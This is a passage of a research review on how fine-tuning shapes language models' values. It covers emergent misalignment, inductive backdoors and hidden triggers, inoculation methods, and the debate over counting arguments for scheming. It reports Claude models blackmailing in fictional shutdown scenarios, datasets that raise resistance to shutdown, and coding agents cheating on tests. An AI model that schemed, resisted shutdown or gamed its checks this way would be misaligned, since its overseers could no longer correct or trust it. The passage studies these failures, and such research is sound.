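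Dubiński and colleagues looked for hidden misalignment by putting the eight open questions inside text that resembled a teacher's request, with a statement that the answer would contain no intentional errors. Across seven seeds, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time with this text and almost never without it. Models trained on secure code stayed near zero either way, so the text alone does not cause bad answers. In GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3%, and 0.4% with a coding template.

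The control therefore holds up well for GPT-4o, the model in the original study. In GPT-4.1, the teaching requests confined some of the misalignment to similar contexts instead of preventing it. The comparison does not show whether the legitimate purpose mattered or whether any distinctive addition to the requests would have had the same effect. An experimenter could test this by adding equally long but irrelevant remarks to the original requests.

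### Why models don't settle on the narrow rule

A preference for the broad rule is informative only if the model could have learned the narrow one. The teaching models wrote insecure code but answered ordinary questions normally, which suggests that the narrow rule can be learned.

Training can also push a model towards the narrow solution. The usual method adds a penalty for changing the model's answers to unrelated prompts:

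loss = error on the bad examples + λ × change in the answers to unrelated prompts,

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The change is a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, warn that this method limits generalization of every kind. A model trained this way may avoid broad misalignment only because nothing it learns spreads.

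Without such a penalty, the broad solution could be easier to learn. It might be more efficient, meaning that a smaller change to the parameters fits the bad examples equally well. It might also be more stable, meaning that the fit survives small disturbances of the parameters. In a 2025 post, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and co-authors argued that models learn the broad solution by default, and Tan and colleagues cite their suggestion that it is more stable. In 2026, Soligo and co-authors reported that the broad and narrow solutions correspond to different directions in a model's internal representations. This makes the two easier to compare but doesn't explain why pretraining would make one easier to reach.

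One possible reason is that pretraining text contains many malicious characters but few people who sabotage code and are otherwise kind. The OpenAI researchers found internal features that resembled a misaligned persona and influenced the effect. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) rejects the persona account and argues that the base model's representations of the particular training data predict how the misalignment spreads. Both accounts attribute the bias to pretraining, much as Lovering and colleagues explained a preference for one grammatical feature by how easily a classifier could extract it.

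Adding good examples to the fine-tuning data shows how specific the learned rule can be. Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with helpful answers to ordinary requests, then asked the eight questions in two ways. The second way used a system prompt (an instruction that comes before the conversation) to tell the model to write its answer as a Python string.

| Model | Ordinary questions, at most 90% insecure code | Python prompt, 20% insecure code | Python prompt, 90% insecure code |
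|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

The helpful answers rule out "be harmful everywhere", but not "be harmful when the prompt looks like code", because none of their prompts looks like code. In the grammar experiments, too, evidence that excluded one rule often failed to exclude a similar one.

Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern with recipes that were poisonous only if they contained fish. When 20% of the recipes were poisonous, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to "Hey I feel bored on a road trip", but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip. The harmless recipes ruled out poisoning all food, but the model could still have learned to behave badly whenever the sea comes up.

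Further training on good data reduces misalignment more, but doesn't eliminate it. After training on 10,000 helpful conversations, a GPT-4o model that had first trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. With the Python prompt, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, which is still very low but about ten times the rate without the prompt.

### Harmless data with a surprising explanation

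In December 2025, *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors*, by Betley and a different group of co-authors, showed that harmless training examples can also change a model's behavior broadly. Its summary, quoted by the security expert Bruce Schneier in *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026), describes a model fine-tuned to use outdated names for birds. The model then behaved as if it were living in the 19th century, and cited the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention. The training data fit both "use old bird names" and "answer as someone from the 19th century would", and the telegraph answer shows that the model had taken on more than old-fashioned vocabulary.

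Another experiment used 90 questions and answers that match Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a preference for Wagner. Each answer is harmless and fits many people, but the full set fits very few. If each answer fit one person in five, and the answers were independent, nine of them together would fit only one person in about two million. Each added example therefore makes "answer as Hitler would" a better explanation of the set, although a model could also memorize the 90 answers.

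Dubiński and colleagues report that the 90 examples asked for the answer in an unusual format, while 3,000 ordinary examples did not. The fine-tuned GPT-4.1 models behaved normally unless a prompt asked for that format. When one did, they gave their name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of their answers to the eight open questions were misaligned. The ordinary examples had taught the models to keep the persona out of their answers when the prompt didn't ask for the format. Helpful conversations had a similar effect on models trained on insecure code.

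A third experiment comes closest to the design of the grammar studies. The model was trained on benevolent goals that match the good Terminator of *Terminator 2*. When the prompt then placed it in 1984, the year the first film's Terminator arrives to kill, the model adopted malevolent goals. The training examples, which showed only good behaviour, fit both "be benevolent" and "be the Terminator". These rules predict different behaviour in 1984, and the model followed the second.

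Such surprises are not rare. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) searched automatically for ordinary-looking datasets that cause any of eight behaviours, including the 19th-century persona. They started with 9,119 candidates, each with about 150 examples, and kept 6,575 that increased the intended behaviour in a small Qwen model. Of these, 72% had the same effect on all five other models tested, the largest of which was eight times the size of the Qwen model.

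For many of these datasets, nobody has named a second rule that the examples fit. In one, the examples are everyday questions and answers, yet the fine-tuned model responds to criticism with repetitive apologies. Most of the datasets also changed more than one behaviour, and some lost their effect when Ye and colleagues trained on them again. Of the 64 datasets they studied closely, 67% made the model more likely to resist being shut down. They think this happened because the fine-tuned model engaged with questions about shutdown, while the original replied with disclaimers or stock refusals. If they are right, the training changed how readily the model answers, and the model may not have inferred anything about shutdown.

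### Supplying another explanation in advance

Tan and colleagues turned the idea behind the teaching control into a general method, which they call inoculation prompting. They add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples, then remove it after fine-tuning. When every example began with "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models trained on insecure code, on cheating at tasks or on unpopular tastes were much less misaligned than models trained without the prompt, though they still wrote insecure code, cheated and expressed odd tastes.

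Inoculation prompting changes the context that the model learns to associate with the answers, but leaves every answer unchanged. It adds no examples that decide between competing generalizations, unlike the inoculation that Warstadt and colleagues used with MSGS.

The clearest demonstration uses mathematics questions whose answers are all in Spanish and all in capitals. Nothing forces a choice between the two traits, so the data aren't ambiguous in the usual sense. The table shows how a small Qwen model, after fine-tuning on these answers, responded to general questions with only one of the traits when the test prompt asked it to be concise.

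| Prompt during training | English in capitals | Spanish without capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2% | 0% |
| "You always respond in Spanish." | 75% | 0% |
| "You always speak in all-caps." | 0% | 96% |

The inoculated models mostly produced a combination that never occurred in the fine-tuning data. The results depend on wording, though. Without the instruction to be concise, the rate fell from 75% to 35%.

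Tan and colleagues' explanation is that the prompt makes the unwanted behaviour less surprising. For each word in the training text, training pushes up the model's score for that word in proportion to

1 − p,

where p is the probability that the model already gives it. If a prompt raises the probability of an insecure line of code from 0.1 to 0.7, the push falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and the model has less reason to change in general. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Inoculation Prompting*, found evidence for this account. The more strongly a prompt brought out the bad behaviour before training, the better it worked as an inoculation.

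Tan and colleagues found support for the same view with a placebo prompt. It closely resembled an effective prompt but didn't mention errors in the code, and it did not prevent the misalignment. In another test, they taught a model that "Alice" answers in German. Putting "You are Alice" before German answers kept German from spreading to another character, but it had no such effect on a model that had never learned about Alice.

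The wording of a training prompt can matter more than its meaning. A model trained on number lists written by another model that loves owls can come to love owls too. Prompting the second model during training with the statement that it hates owls blocked this transfer, but saying that it loves birds did not. Tan and colleagues suspect that the second model had learned to favour the word "owl" itself.

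### What inoculation leaves behind

A model may learn to behave badly only when something like the training prompt is present. Dubiński and colleagues tested this with the Hitler data and the training prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten runs, the models rarely or never identified as Hitler without a system prompt. With the training prompt, they did so almost every time, far above the 31% rate for models trained without inoculation. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often triggered the persona. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", the rate reached 90% in some runs and stayed at 0% in others.

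Inoculated models trained on insecure code reacted similarly to the harmless-looking prompt "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI". Part of the apparent benefit of inoculation therefore comes from testing the model without its training prompt. Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke have argued that training with a fixed prompt can make any trait, including a good one, depend on that prompt. This doesn't fully explain the insecure-code results, because a fixed but irrelevant prompt, which Tan and colleagues used as a placebo, did not reduce the misalignment.

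Training a model on its own answers reduces the problem. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers, using a prompt that asked for wrong answers. When they tested it with the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to the eight questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if another model had written them. This may help explain why inoculation works better in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts. Riché and colleagues cite a result from Anthropic in which inoculation cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90%.

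In June 2026, Riché and colleagues replaced the prompt with an inoculation adapter, a small, removable set of parameters added to a model.

1. They train an adapter on examples that show only the unwanted trait.
2. They freeze it, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on data that show both the wanted and the unwanted trait.
3. They discard the first adapter and keep the second.

While the first adapter is in place, the model already shows the unwanted trait, so training pushes the second adapter less toward learning it. Two controls tested this explanation in nine experiments across five model families. A frozen adapter with random parameters had about the same effect as no inoculation. An adapter trained on an unrelated trait helped in some experiments, but clearly less than one trained on the unwanted trait, and it also weakened the wanted trait. What the adapter was trained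 on therefore matters, though attaching any trained adapter may also make what the model learns depend on that adapter being present.

Adapters can also stop a model from learning abilities that no prompt brings out. In one experiment, all the training answers were in French, encoded with a letter-shifting cipher that the model could not use on request. With an inoculation adapter for the cipher, the model learned to answer in ordinary French without reliably learning the cipher, although this training included no unencoded French. Inoculation prompting did not stop the model from learning the cipher.

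Riché and colleagues detected no hidden triggers with the simplest kind of adapter in three experiments designed to find them. But this adapter preserved less of the wanted trait than prompting did, and variants that preserved more of it brought some triggers back. Averaged over all nine experiments, the adapters had the best trade-offs, but the uncertainty is large. The intervals reported for single experiments cover variation between answers but not between training runs.

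### When good conduct spreads

Anthropic had the reverse problem, in which good behaviour did not generalise far enough. Its Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in fictional scenarios where they acted as agents and faced being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) attributes this mainly to a gap in the safety training, rather than to training that rewarded such behaviour or to training in other skills. Nearly all of the safety training was conversations in which the model used no tools, so it was consistent with both "behave well" and "behave well in conversations".

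They tried several ways to close the gap in Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows the average rate of misaligned actions in three kinds of scenario: blackmail, research sabotage, and framing someone for a crime.

| Additional training | Amount of text | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Resisting them with ethical reasoning | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
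| The same, with more examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advising users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The second and third rows show the same good actions, but only the third consistently gives reasons. The actions alone fit many rules, such as "don't take this kind of bait", and the reasons exclude some of them. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that reasons matter more than actions. The advice data are the stronger evidence, because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so it can't succeed by copying actions from training.

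The result depended on the quality of the answers. As the last step in preparing the advice data, a Claude model rewrote each answer to agree more closely with Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Without that step, the rate of misaligned actions was 19%. Rewriting can change the advice as well as the reasons for it, so a dataset with the same advice and no reasons would better isolate the effect of the reasons.

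Differences in how surprising the examples were to the model may also explain part of the table. The model already resisted most temptations, so examples of this taught it little, whereas the reasoned answers were further from what it would have written. Kutasov and colleagues report something like inoculation in reverse, in which very good answers reduced misalignment more when they followed a prompt encouraging ruthlessness, presumably because the prompt made them more surprising.

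Kutasov and colleagues also trained on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AI systems, a method close to model spec midtraining. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. Many of the stories showed characters setting boundaries and handling criticism calmly, but the researchers acknowledge that any stories about kind and ethical AI systems might have worked just as well.

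In a separate experiment, they added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of the conversations used in reinforcement learning. The user's requests stayed the same, and the tools were of no use for them. Behaviour in the agent scenarios still improved faster than with the plain conversations alone. This fits the idea that the model had treated the absence of tools as one of the conditions for behaving well, although the new system prompts may also have contributed.

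## Predicting how values will generalize before training

Researchers learned how far insecure code or ethical advice would change a model only after training the model on it and testing the result. A developer with dozens of values to instil can't test every combination this way, and the side effects are hard to predict. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (Liu, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Ibrahim and co-authors that training models to be warmer also made them more sycophantic and error-prone.

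Some forecasts use measurements of the model before training. Others use general arguments about which goals training tends to produce, and researchers have used these arguments mainly to judge the risk of scheming.

### A score for how one value affects another

Liu and colleagues started from Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which other researchers had split into 211 behaviours. They kept 66 that a model can show or fail to show in a single reply, such as giving honest feedback on creative work, avoiding a preachy tone and admitting uncertainty. They fine-tuned models on one of these at a time and measured the effect on the others.

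The experiments used four pretrained models (OLMo3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and Qwen3 with 8 and 30 billion) and two training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates 5,000 synthetic answers that show the value. In direct preference optimization (DPO), it learns from 4,000 pairs of existing answers to favour the one that fits the value better. Public data had enough suitable pairs for only 49 of the 66 values, so the comparison covers training on those 49 and testing on all 66.

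The test consists of 11,188 situations in which two values conflict. In one, a user wants a definite yes or no about whether to prune roses before a frost, and the model can either give a confident answer or admit that it depends. A second model rates how well each reply fits a value. The first model's score on a value, from 0 to 1, is its average rating across all the situations involving that value.

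Let a be a model's score on one value before fine-tuning on another, and a′ its score afterwards. The generalization score is

G = (a′ − a) / (1 − a) if the score rises, and
G = (a′ − a) / a if it falls.

Suppose a model scores 0.6 on admitting uncertainty. If training on honest feedback raises the score to 0.7, it closes a quarter of the gap to 1, so G = 0.1 / 0.4 = 0.25. If the score instead drops to 0.45, it has fallen by a quarter, so G = −0.15 / 0.6 = −0.25.

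The training usually had the intended effect, closing an average of 26% to 42% of the gap on the trained value, depending on the model and method. It also affected other values considerably. When Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model with DPO, the average G was 0.33 for the trained value, while scores for the other values moved up or down by an average of 0.18. The largest drop was 0.79.

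### Comparing activations before training

To forecast these scores, Liu and colleagues represented each value as a list of numbers and calculated how similar the lists were. They tried five kinds of list. For the simplest, they ran a written description of each value through an embedding model, which gives similar numbers to texts with similar meanings.

The most successful prediction methods used activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes text. To make a persona vector, for example, Liu and colleagues had the pretrained model write answers that supported a value and answers that opposed it, then subtracted the average activations for the opposing answers from those for the supporting ones.

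The best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the generalization scores, compared with 0.05 for the written descriptions. Rank correlation measures how well a forecast puts the outcomes in order. Applying the same embedding model to example answers instead of descriptions also helped, though less than using activations. The way a value shows up in behaviour apparently predicts its generalization better than the way people word it.

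No method based on similarity could reach a correlation of 1, because the similarity between two values is the same in both directions, but the effects of training may not be. For example, training on honesty may affect tact more than training on tact affects honesty. Liu and colleagues estimated the highest possible correlation by averaging the scores for the two directions and correlating the averages with the original scores, which gave 0.89. This estimate is somewhat too high, because the averages contain the same measurement errors as the original scores.

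To see how useful a correlation of 0.45 is, suppose a developer is worried about 1,000 possible side effects but can test only 100. The table shows how many of the 100 worst side effects the developer would find by testing the 100 that each forecast ranks worst. The calculation assumes that forecasts and outcomes follow a joint normal distribution, a two-dimensional bell curve.

| Forecast | Rank correlation | Chance of ordering two side effects correctly | Worst 100 found |
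|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0 | 50% | 10 |
| Similarity of descriptions | 0.05 | 52% | 12 |
| Similarity of activations | 0.45 | 65% | 30 |
| Trial with the other training method | 0.65 | 73% | 44 |
| Trial on another model, same method | 0.91 | 87% | 72 |

By using activations to choose what to test, the developer would find three times as many of the worst side effects as by choosing at random, but would still miss 70 of them. A correlation of 0.45 can therefore help the developer decide what to test first, but it isn't strong enough to show which tests are safe to skip.

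The last two rows come from Liu and colleagues, who correlated the generalization scores from their eight combinations of model and method for another purpose. Scores from different models with the same method correlated at 0.87 to 0.94, while scores from different methods correlated at 0.58 to 0.69. Fine-tuning a small model and measuring the side effects therefore predicts a larger model's results much better than comparing activations does. It takes one small training run per value, which is little compute for a large developer.

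In the trials, all the models were trained with the same method on the same examples, and the test situations and judge stayed the same, advantages that a real forecast might lack. Some values may also improve regardless of what a model trains on, which would raise the correlations. Small models can't show effects that depend on abilities they lack, such as recognizing a test. Agreement on broad values may not extend to rarer effects, since Wen and colleagues found that neighbouring checkpoints of one model reacted differently to the same bad examples.

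Activations may be more useful for predicting how well several values fit together, where there are too many combinations to try. Liu and colleagues trained the smaller Qwen3 model on 64 sets of six values. They measured each set's coherence as the average similarity between its values' persona vectors. They then gave each trained model a conversation in which it appeared to have written a reply that violated one of its values, and the user asked for more. Models trained on more coherent sets returned to their values more often, with a correlation of 0.43. Coherence based on written descriptions had a correlation of only 0.12, which was not statistically significant.

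None of this directly tests how models generalize in poverty-of-the-stimulus experiments, because Liu and colleagues selected their training examples to show one particular value. An experimenter could test the forecast on ambiguous data such as the cheese conversations, which fit both valuing affordability and supporting America. They would compute one vector for the conversations and one for each value, predict that the model will adopt the value with the closer vector, and repeat this for many pairs of values. If models adopted the more distant value just as often, similarity between activations would not predict inductive bias.

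### Extractability when a model learns from rewards

Cruz and colleagues examined whether extractability, Lovering and colleagues' predictor, still works when the model learns from rewards instead of from correct answers.

In one experiment, GPT-2 was trained to continue film reviews. It earned a reward for positive text if the prompt had a target feature, and for negative text otherwise. In one task, the target feature was a rating above 6 out of 10, and the spurious feature was the word "review" before the rating. When the two features always appeared together in training, GPT-2 did better on prompts with only one of them if the target feature was relatively easy to extract.

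The number of counterexamples GPT-2 needed also depended on extractability. When the target features were easiest to extract, GPT-2 did well on prompts that had only the spurious feature, even though it had trained on none. In three other tasks, with progressively less extractable target features, counterexamples had to make up 1%, 5% and 50% of the training prompts.

The results were less clear for prompts with only the target feature, which never occurred in training. Counterexamples helped on these prompts in the rating task but not reliably in the other tasks, perhaps because GPT-2 had learned that both features were necessary. In the hardest task, a large share of counterexamples made GPT-2 write negative text even when both features were present. Cruz and colleagues also discarded runs that failed on prompts with neither feature, so the pattern applies only to runs that handled those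 prompts correctly.

Later predictors estimate the effects of whole datasets. One of the activation-based methods that Liu and colleagues tested comes from Sun and co-authors, who used it in 2026 to predict how particular training data would change a model's values. The method calculates the direction in which training on a set of examples would shift the model's activations, so it uses information about both the examples and the model.

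Baines and colleagues' charter midtraining had much less effect with reinforcement learning than with ordinary fine-tuning. Extractability alone cannot explain this difference, because a value is equally extractable before either method begins. A forecast therefore also has to account for the training method.

Midtraining could also show whether extractability causes models to adopt one value over another. If more midtraining text about a value helped models learn it much faster from clear examples, but models fine-tuned on ambiguous examples adopted it no more often, then extractability would not be the cause.

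### Counting the goals that lead to scheming

These measurements require a model whose values researchers can test. Scheming is harder to study because a competent schemer would pass the test. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers whether advanced AI systems will do well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later. One argument for expecting this depends on the number of possible goals:

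1. An AI that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific goal to earn a high reward. If training rewards it for collecting gold coins, for example, it has to want gold coins or something very similar.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as making paperclips or spreading happiness, because doing well in training would help it gain the power to pursue that goal.
3. Many more schemers than non-schemers would therefore earn a high reward.
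4. So, other things being equal, training will probably produce a schemer.

*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) gives the general form of a counting argument, in which if a large majority of possibilities are of one kind, that kind is more likely unless there is a strong reason to expect the other. Schemers and non-schemers get the same reward, so in the Bayesian terms used for grammar, the reward leaves the prior odds unchanged. Step 4 then assumes that these odds equal the number of schemers divided by the number of non-schemers.

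Carlsmith doubts that assumption and compares it to guessing where someone went to eat. If their town has ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one, a Chinese restaurant seems likely, but that ratio matters much less if they prefer Mexican food. Training can also be very selective. Even if there were 2¹⁰⁰ schemers for every non-schemer, 100 training steps that each halved the odds of getting a schemer would cancel the imbalance, and a large training run may have more than a million steps.

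Carlsmith relies instead on a "hazy" version of the counting argument, in which the many routes to scheming are a reason to take the possibility seriously until someone explains why training would avoid it. Partly on this basis, he estimates about a 25% chance of scheming in a goal-directed AI that understands its situation, is somewhat more capable than people, and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks.

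### Whether the number of goals is evidence

Belrose and Pope (2024) reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks never generalize. They use an experiment in which a network was trained on 992 examples of four-digit addition. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible sums. Almost all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to most of the other problems, yet the network learned to add.

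Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and co-authors, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on their training data and no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training avoids such solutions even though they lie close to good ones. Belrose and Pope conclude that the number of possible goals is not evidence about which goal a model will learn unless we also know which solutions training tends to produce. They put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at 0.1% or less.

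Carlsmith replied that a reason to take a possibility seriously can be sound even if the possibility turns out to be false. We learn little about where Bob eats from the fact that he went golfing last week in a town with more cinemas than golf courses. Similarly, the addition result would count against scheming only if it were evidence of a bias in training that also disfavours schemers. That isn't obvious, since a schemer pursues the same goal on familiar and unfamiliar problems.

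Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that Belrose and Pope should have counted parameter settings rather than functions, because training searches through parameters. A simple function can correspond to many more parameter settings than a complicated one. For example, suppose every program is 20 bits long and ignores the bits it doesn't need. A rule that needs 5 bits leaves 15 free, so 2¹⁵ programs carry it out, while a rule that needs 12 bits leaves 8 free, so only 2⁸ do. A random program is then 128 times more likely to follow the first rule. Counting programs therefore favours simple rules and doesn't imply that networks fail to generalize.

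Defenders of the essay answered that the outcome now depends on how training distributes probability over parameters, so the counting no longer contributes to the argument. Hubinger accepted that researchers don't yet understand that distribution well enough to calculate with it. Both sides therefore need to know more about this inductive bias.

The grammar experiments count against the strict version of the argument. Countless rules with arbitrary exceptions fit the question data, but networks mostly adopted one of two simple rules or a mixture of simple patterns. The experiments also count against the essay's broader claim that deep learning strongly favours the generalizations people want. Many networks learned a consistent but wrong rule, fronting the first auxiliary rather than the main-clause auxiliary, just as the CoinRun agent learned to run right rather than to reach the coin.

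An experimenter could test the hazy version without a schemer by writing ambiguous examples that fit an intended goal and either one or twenty unintended ones, with each unintended goal equally easy to learn. If models adopted an unintended goal no more often with twenty than with one, the number of unintended goals would be irrelevant to the forecast.

### How much simplicity could matter

A related argument holds that training favours simple solutions, and that a schemer can have a simpler goal because many different goals would lead to scheming. Carlsmith estimates that if a model with a trillion parameters uses at most 1% of them to represent 10,000 complex concepts, each concept takes about a million parameters. Leaving out the concept of honesty would then save about a millionth of the model's parameters.

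Even this estimate overstates how much simplicity a schemer gains from its goal, because a schemer needs the concept of honesty to appear honest. It avoids only the added complexity of turning a concept it already has into a goal. But it also has to work out why good behaviour serves its purpose and watch for chances to stop. Carlsmith guesses that the burden of this extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of the simpler goal.

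Belrose and Pope offer another parody argument. A network that gave the same answer to every unfamiliar problem would be very simple outside its training data, yet networks don't do this. Carlsmith replies that fitting the training data and then switching to a constant isn't simple. Belrose and Pope also note that networks tend to learn functions whose output changes little when the input does, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour abruptly in response to subtle cues. This evidence is relevant, but it comes from functions much simpler than an AI agent's behaviour.

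Researchers can't use the argument to make a forecast until they specify a measure of simplicity, which depends on how the network represents the goals. None of the measures Wen and colleagues tried on their checkpoints was reliable. A fair test would fix the measure in advance, use it to rank the two goals in each of several pairs that researchers can detect, and train models on examples that fit both goals. If models learned the more complex goal as often as the simpler one, that measure would be no use for predicting values.

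### The behavioral selection model

In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which combines such preferences with the effects of reward. It treats an AI's decisions as the product of many internal patterns, such as a habit of passing tests or a desire for reward. Training strengthens a pattern when the behaviour it causes earns a high reward. One can judge whether a motive will gain influence by asking what an AI with that motive would do in training and how training would change the AI as a result.

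Several very different motives earn equally high reward when, for example, a coding agent is rewarded for passing tests and for getting high grades on its work from a second model.

| Motive | Why it earns a high reward | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|
| Wanting reward or something close to it | It pursues the reward directly | Continues to do whatever it expects feedback to favour |
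| Scheming | A high reward keeps it in use, which helps with a long-term goal | Tries to gain power |
| A patchwork of narrower drives | Each drive earns rewards in its own situations | Depends on the drives, and may resemble training |

The motive the developer intended may do slightly worse than all three, because an agent that wants to write correct code will fail a faulty test, while one that wants to pass the test will cheat.

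The three motives in the table earn the same reward, so selection by behaviour doesn't favour any of them. Mallen and Shlegeris use "implicit priors" to mean every other influence on which motive a model ends up with. Pretraining is one, because a model begins by imitating human text. Simplicity and the number of possible goals may favour scheming, while a preference for short reasoning may favour the patchwork. The framework doesn't specify how strong these influences are, so it can predict which motives reward will weaken, but not which of the equally rewarded ones a model will have.

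Testing before release adds a second round of selection. A developer can credibly offer an AI a high reward for doing something harmful. An AI that wants reward will accept and reveal its motive, but one that wants to remain in use will refuse. Repeated testing can therefore remove reward-seekers and leave competent schemers.

A later mathematical version leads to more specific predictions. It writes the average reward on a task as

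p × r + (1 − p) × h,

where p is how often the model reasons about the reward, r is its average reward when it does so, and h is its average reward when it relies on habits particular to the task. Suppose p = 1%, r = 0.8 and h = 0.5. Reasoning about reward pays better, but the habits get 99% of the practice. On a single task, h may catch up with r before p has grown much, and the advantage then disappears.

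Training on many different tasks can change the outcome. If reasoning about reward carries over between tasks and the habits don't, every task strengthens the same reasoning, while each habit has to develop separately. Reward-seeking should therefore become more likely as training becomes more varied, and a model that starts with a lower p should need more variety. An experimenter could test this by training copies of a small model on 1, 10 and 100 kinds of task and measuring how often they reason about reward. If they didn't do so more often with more kinds of task, even though the reasoning led to more reward and carried over between tasks, the equation would be missing something important.

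The broader framework is harder to refute, because a supporter can attribute any surprising result to an implicit prior. It becomes testable if researchers measure these priors before training. Mallen and Shlegeris also say the framework could fail if early training determines what the model explores later. For example, a model penalized early on for cheating may never discover a subtler form of cheating that would have been rewarded. Researchers could test for this by training copies of a model on the same tasks in different orders. If the copies' motives depended strongly on the order, knowing the rewards and the starting point would not be enough to predict them.

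Mallen later wrote that the original account should have been clearer about what it omits, especially an AI's own reflection and deliberation, which might turn out to be the main source of its motives. Culture also shapes human motives a great deal, and Mallen expects AI motives to keep changing while systems are in use, as they gain better memory and communicate more with one another. Researchers could test this by measuring how a model chooses between two values, letting copies of it discuss those values at length and keep notes, and then measuring again. If the choices changed substantially without further training, even a perfect account of training would not predict the values the model acts on.
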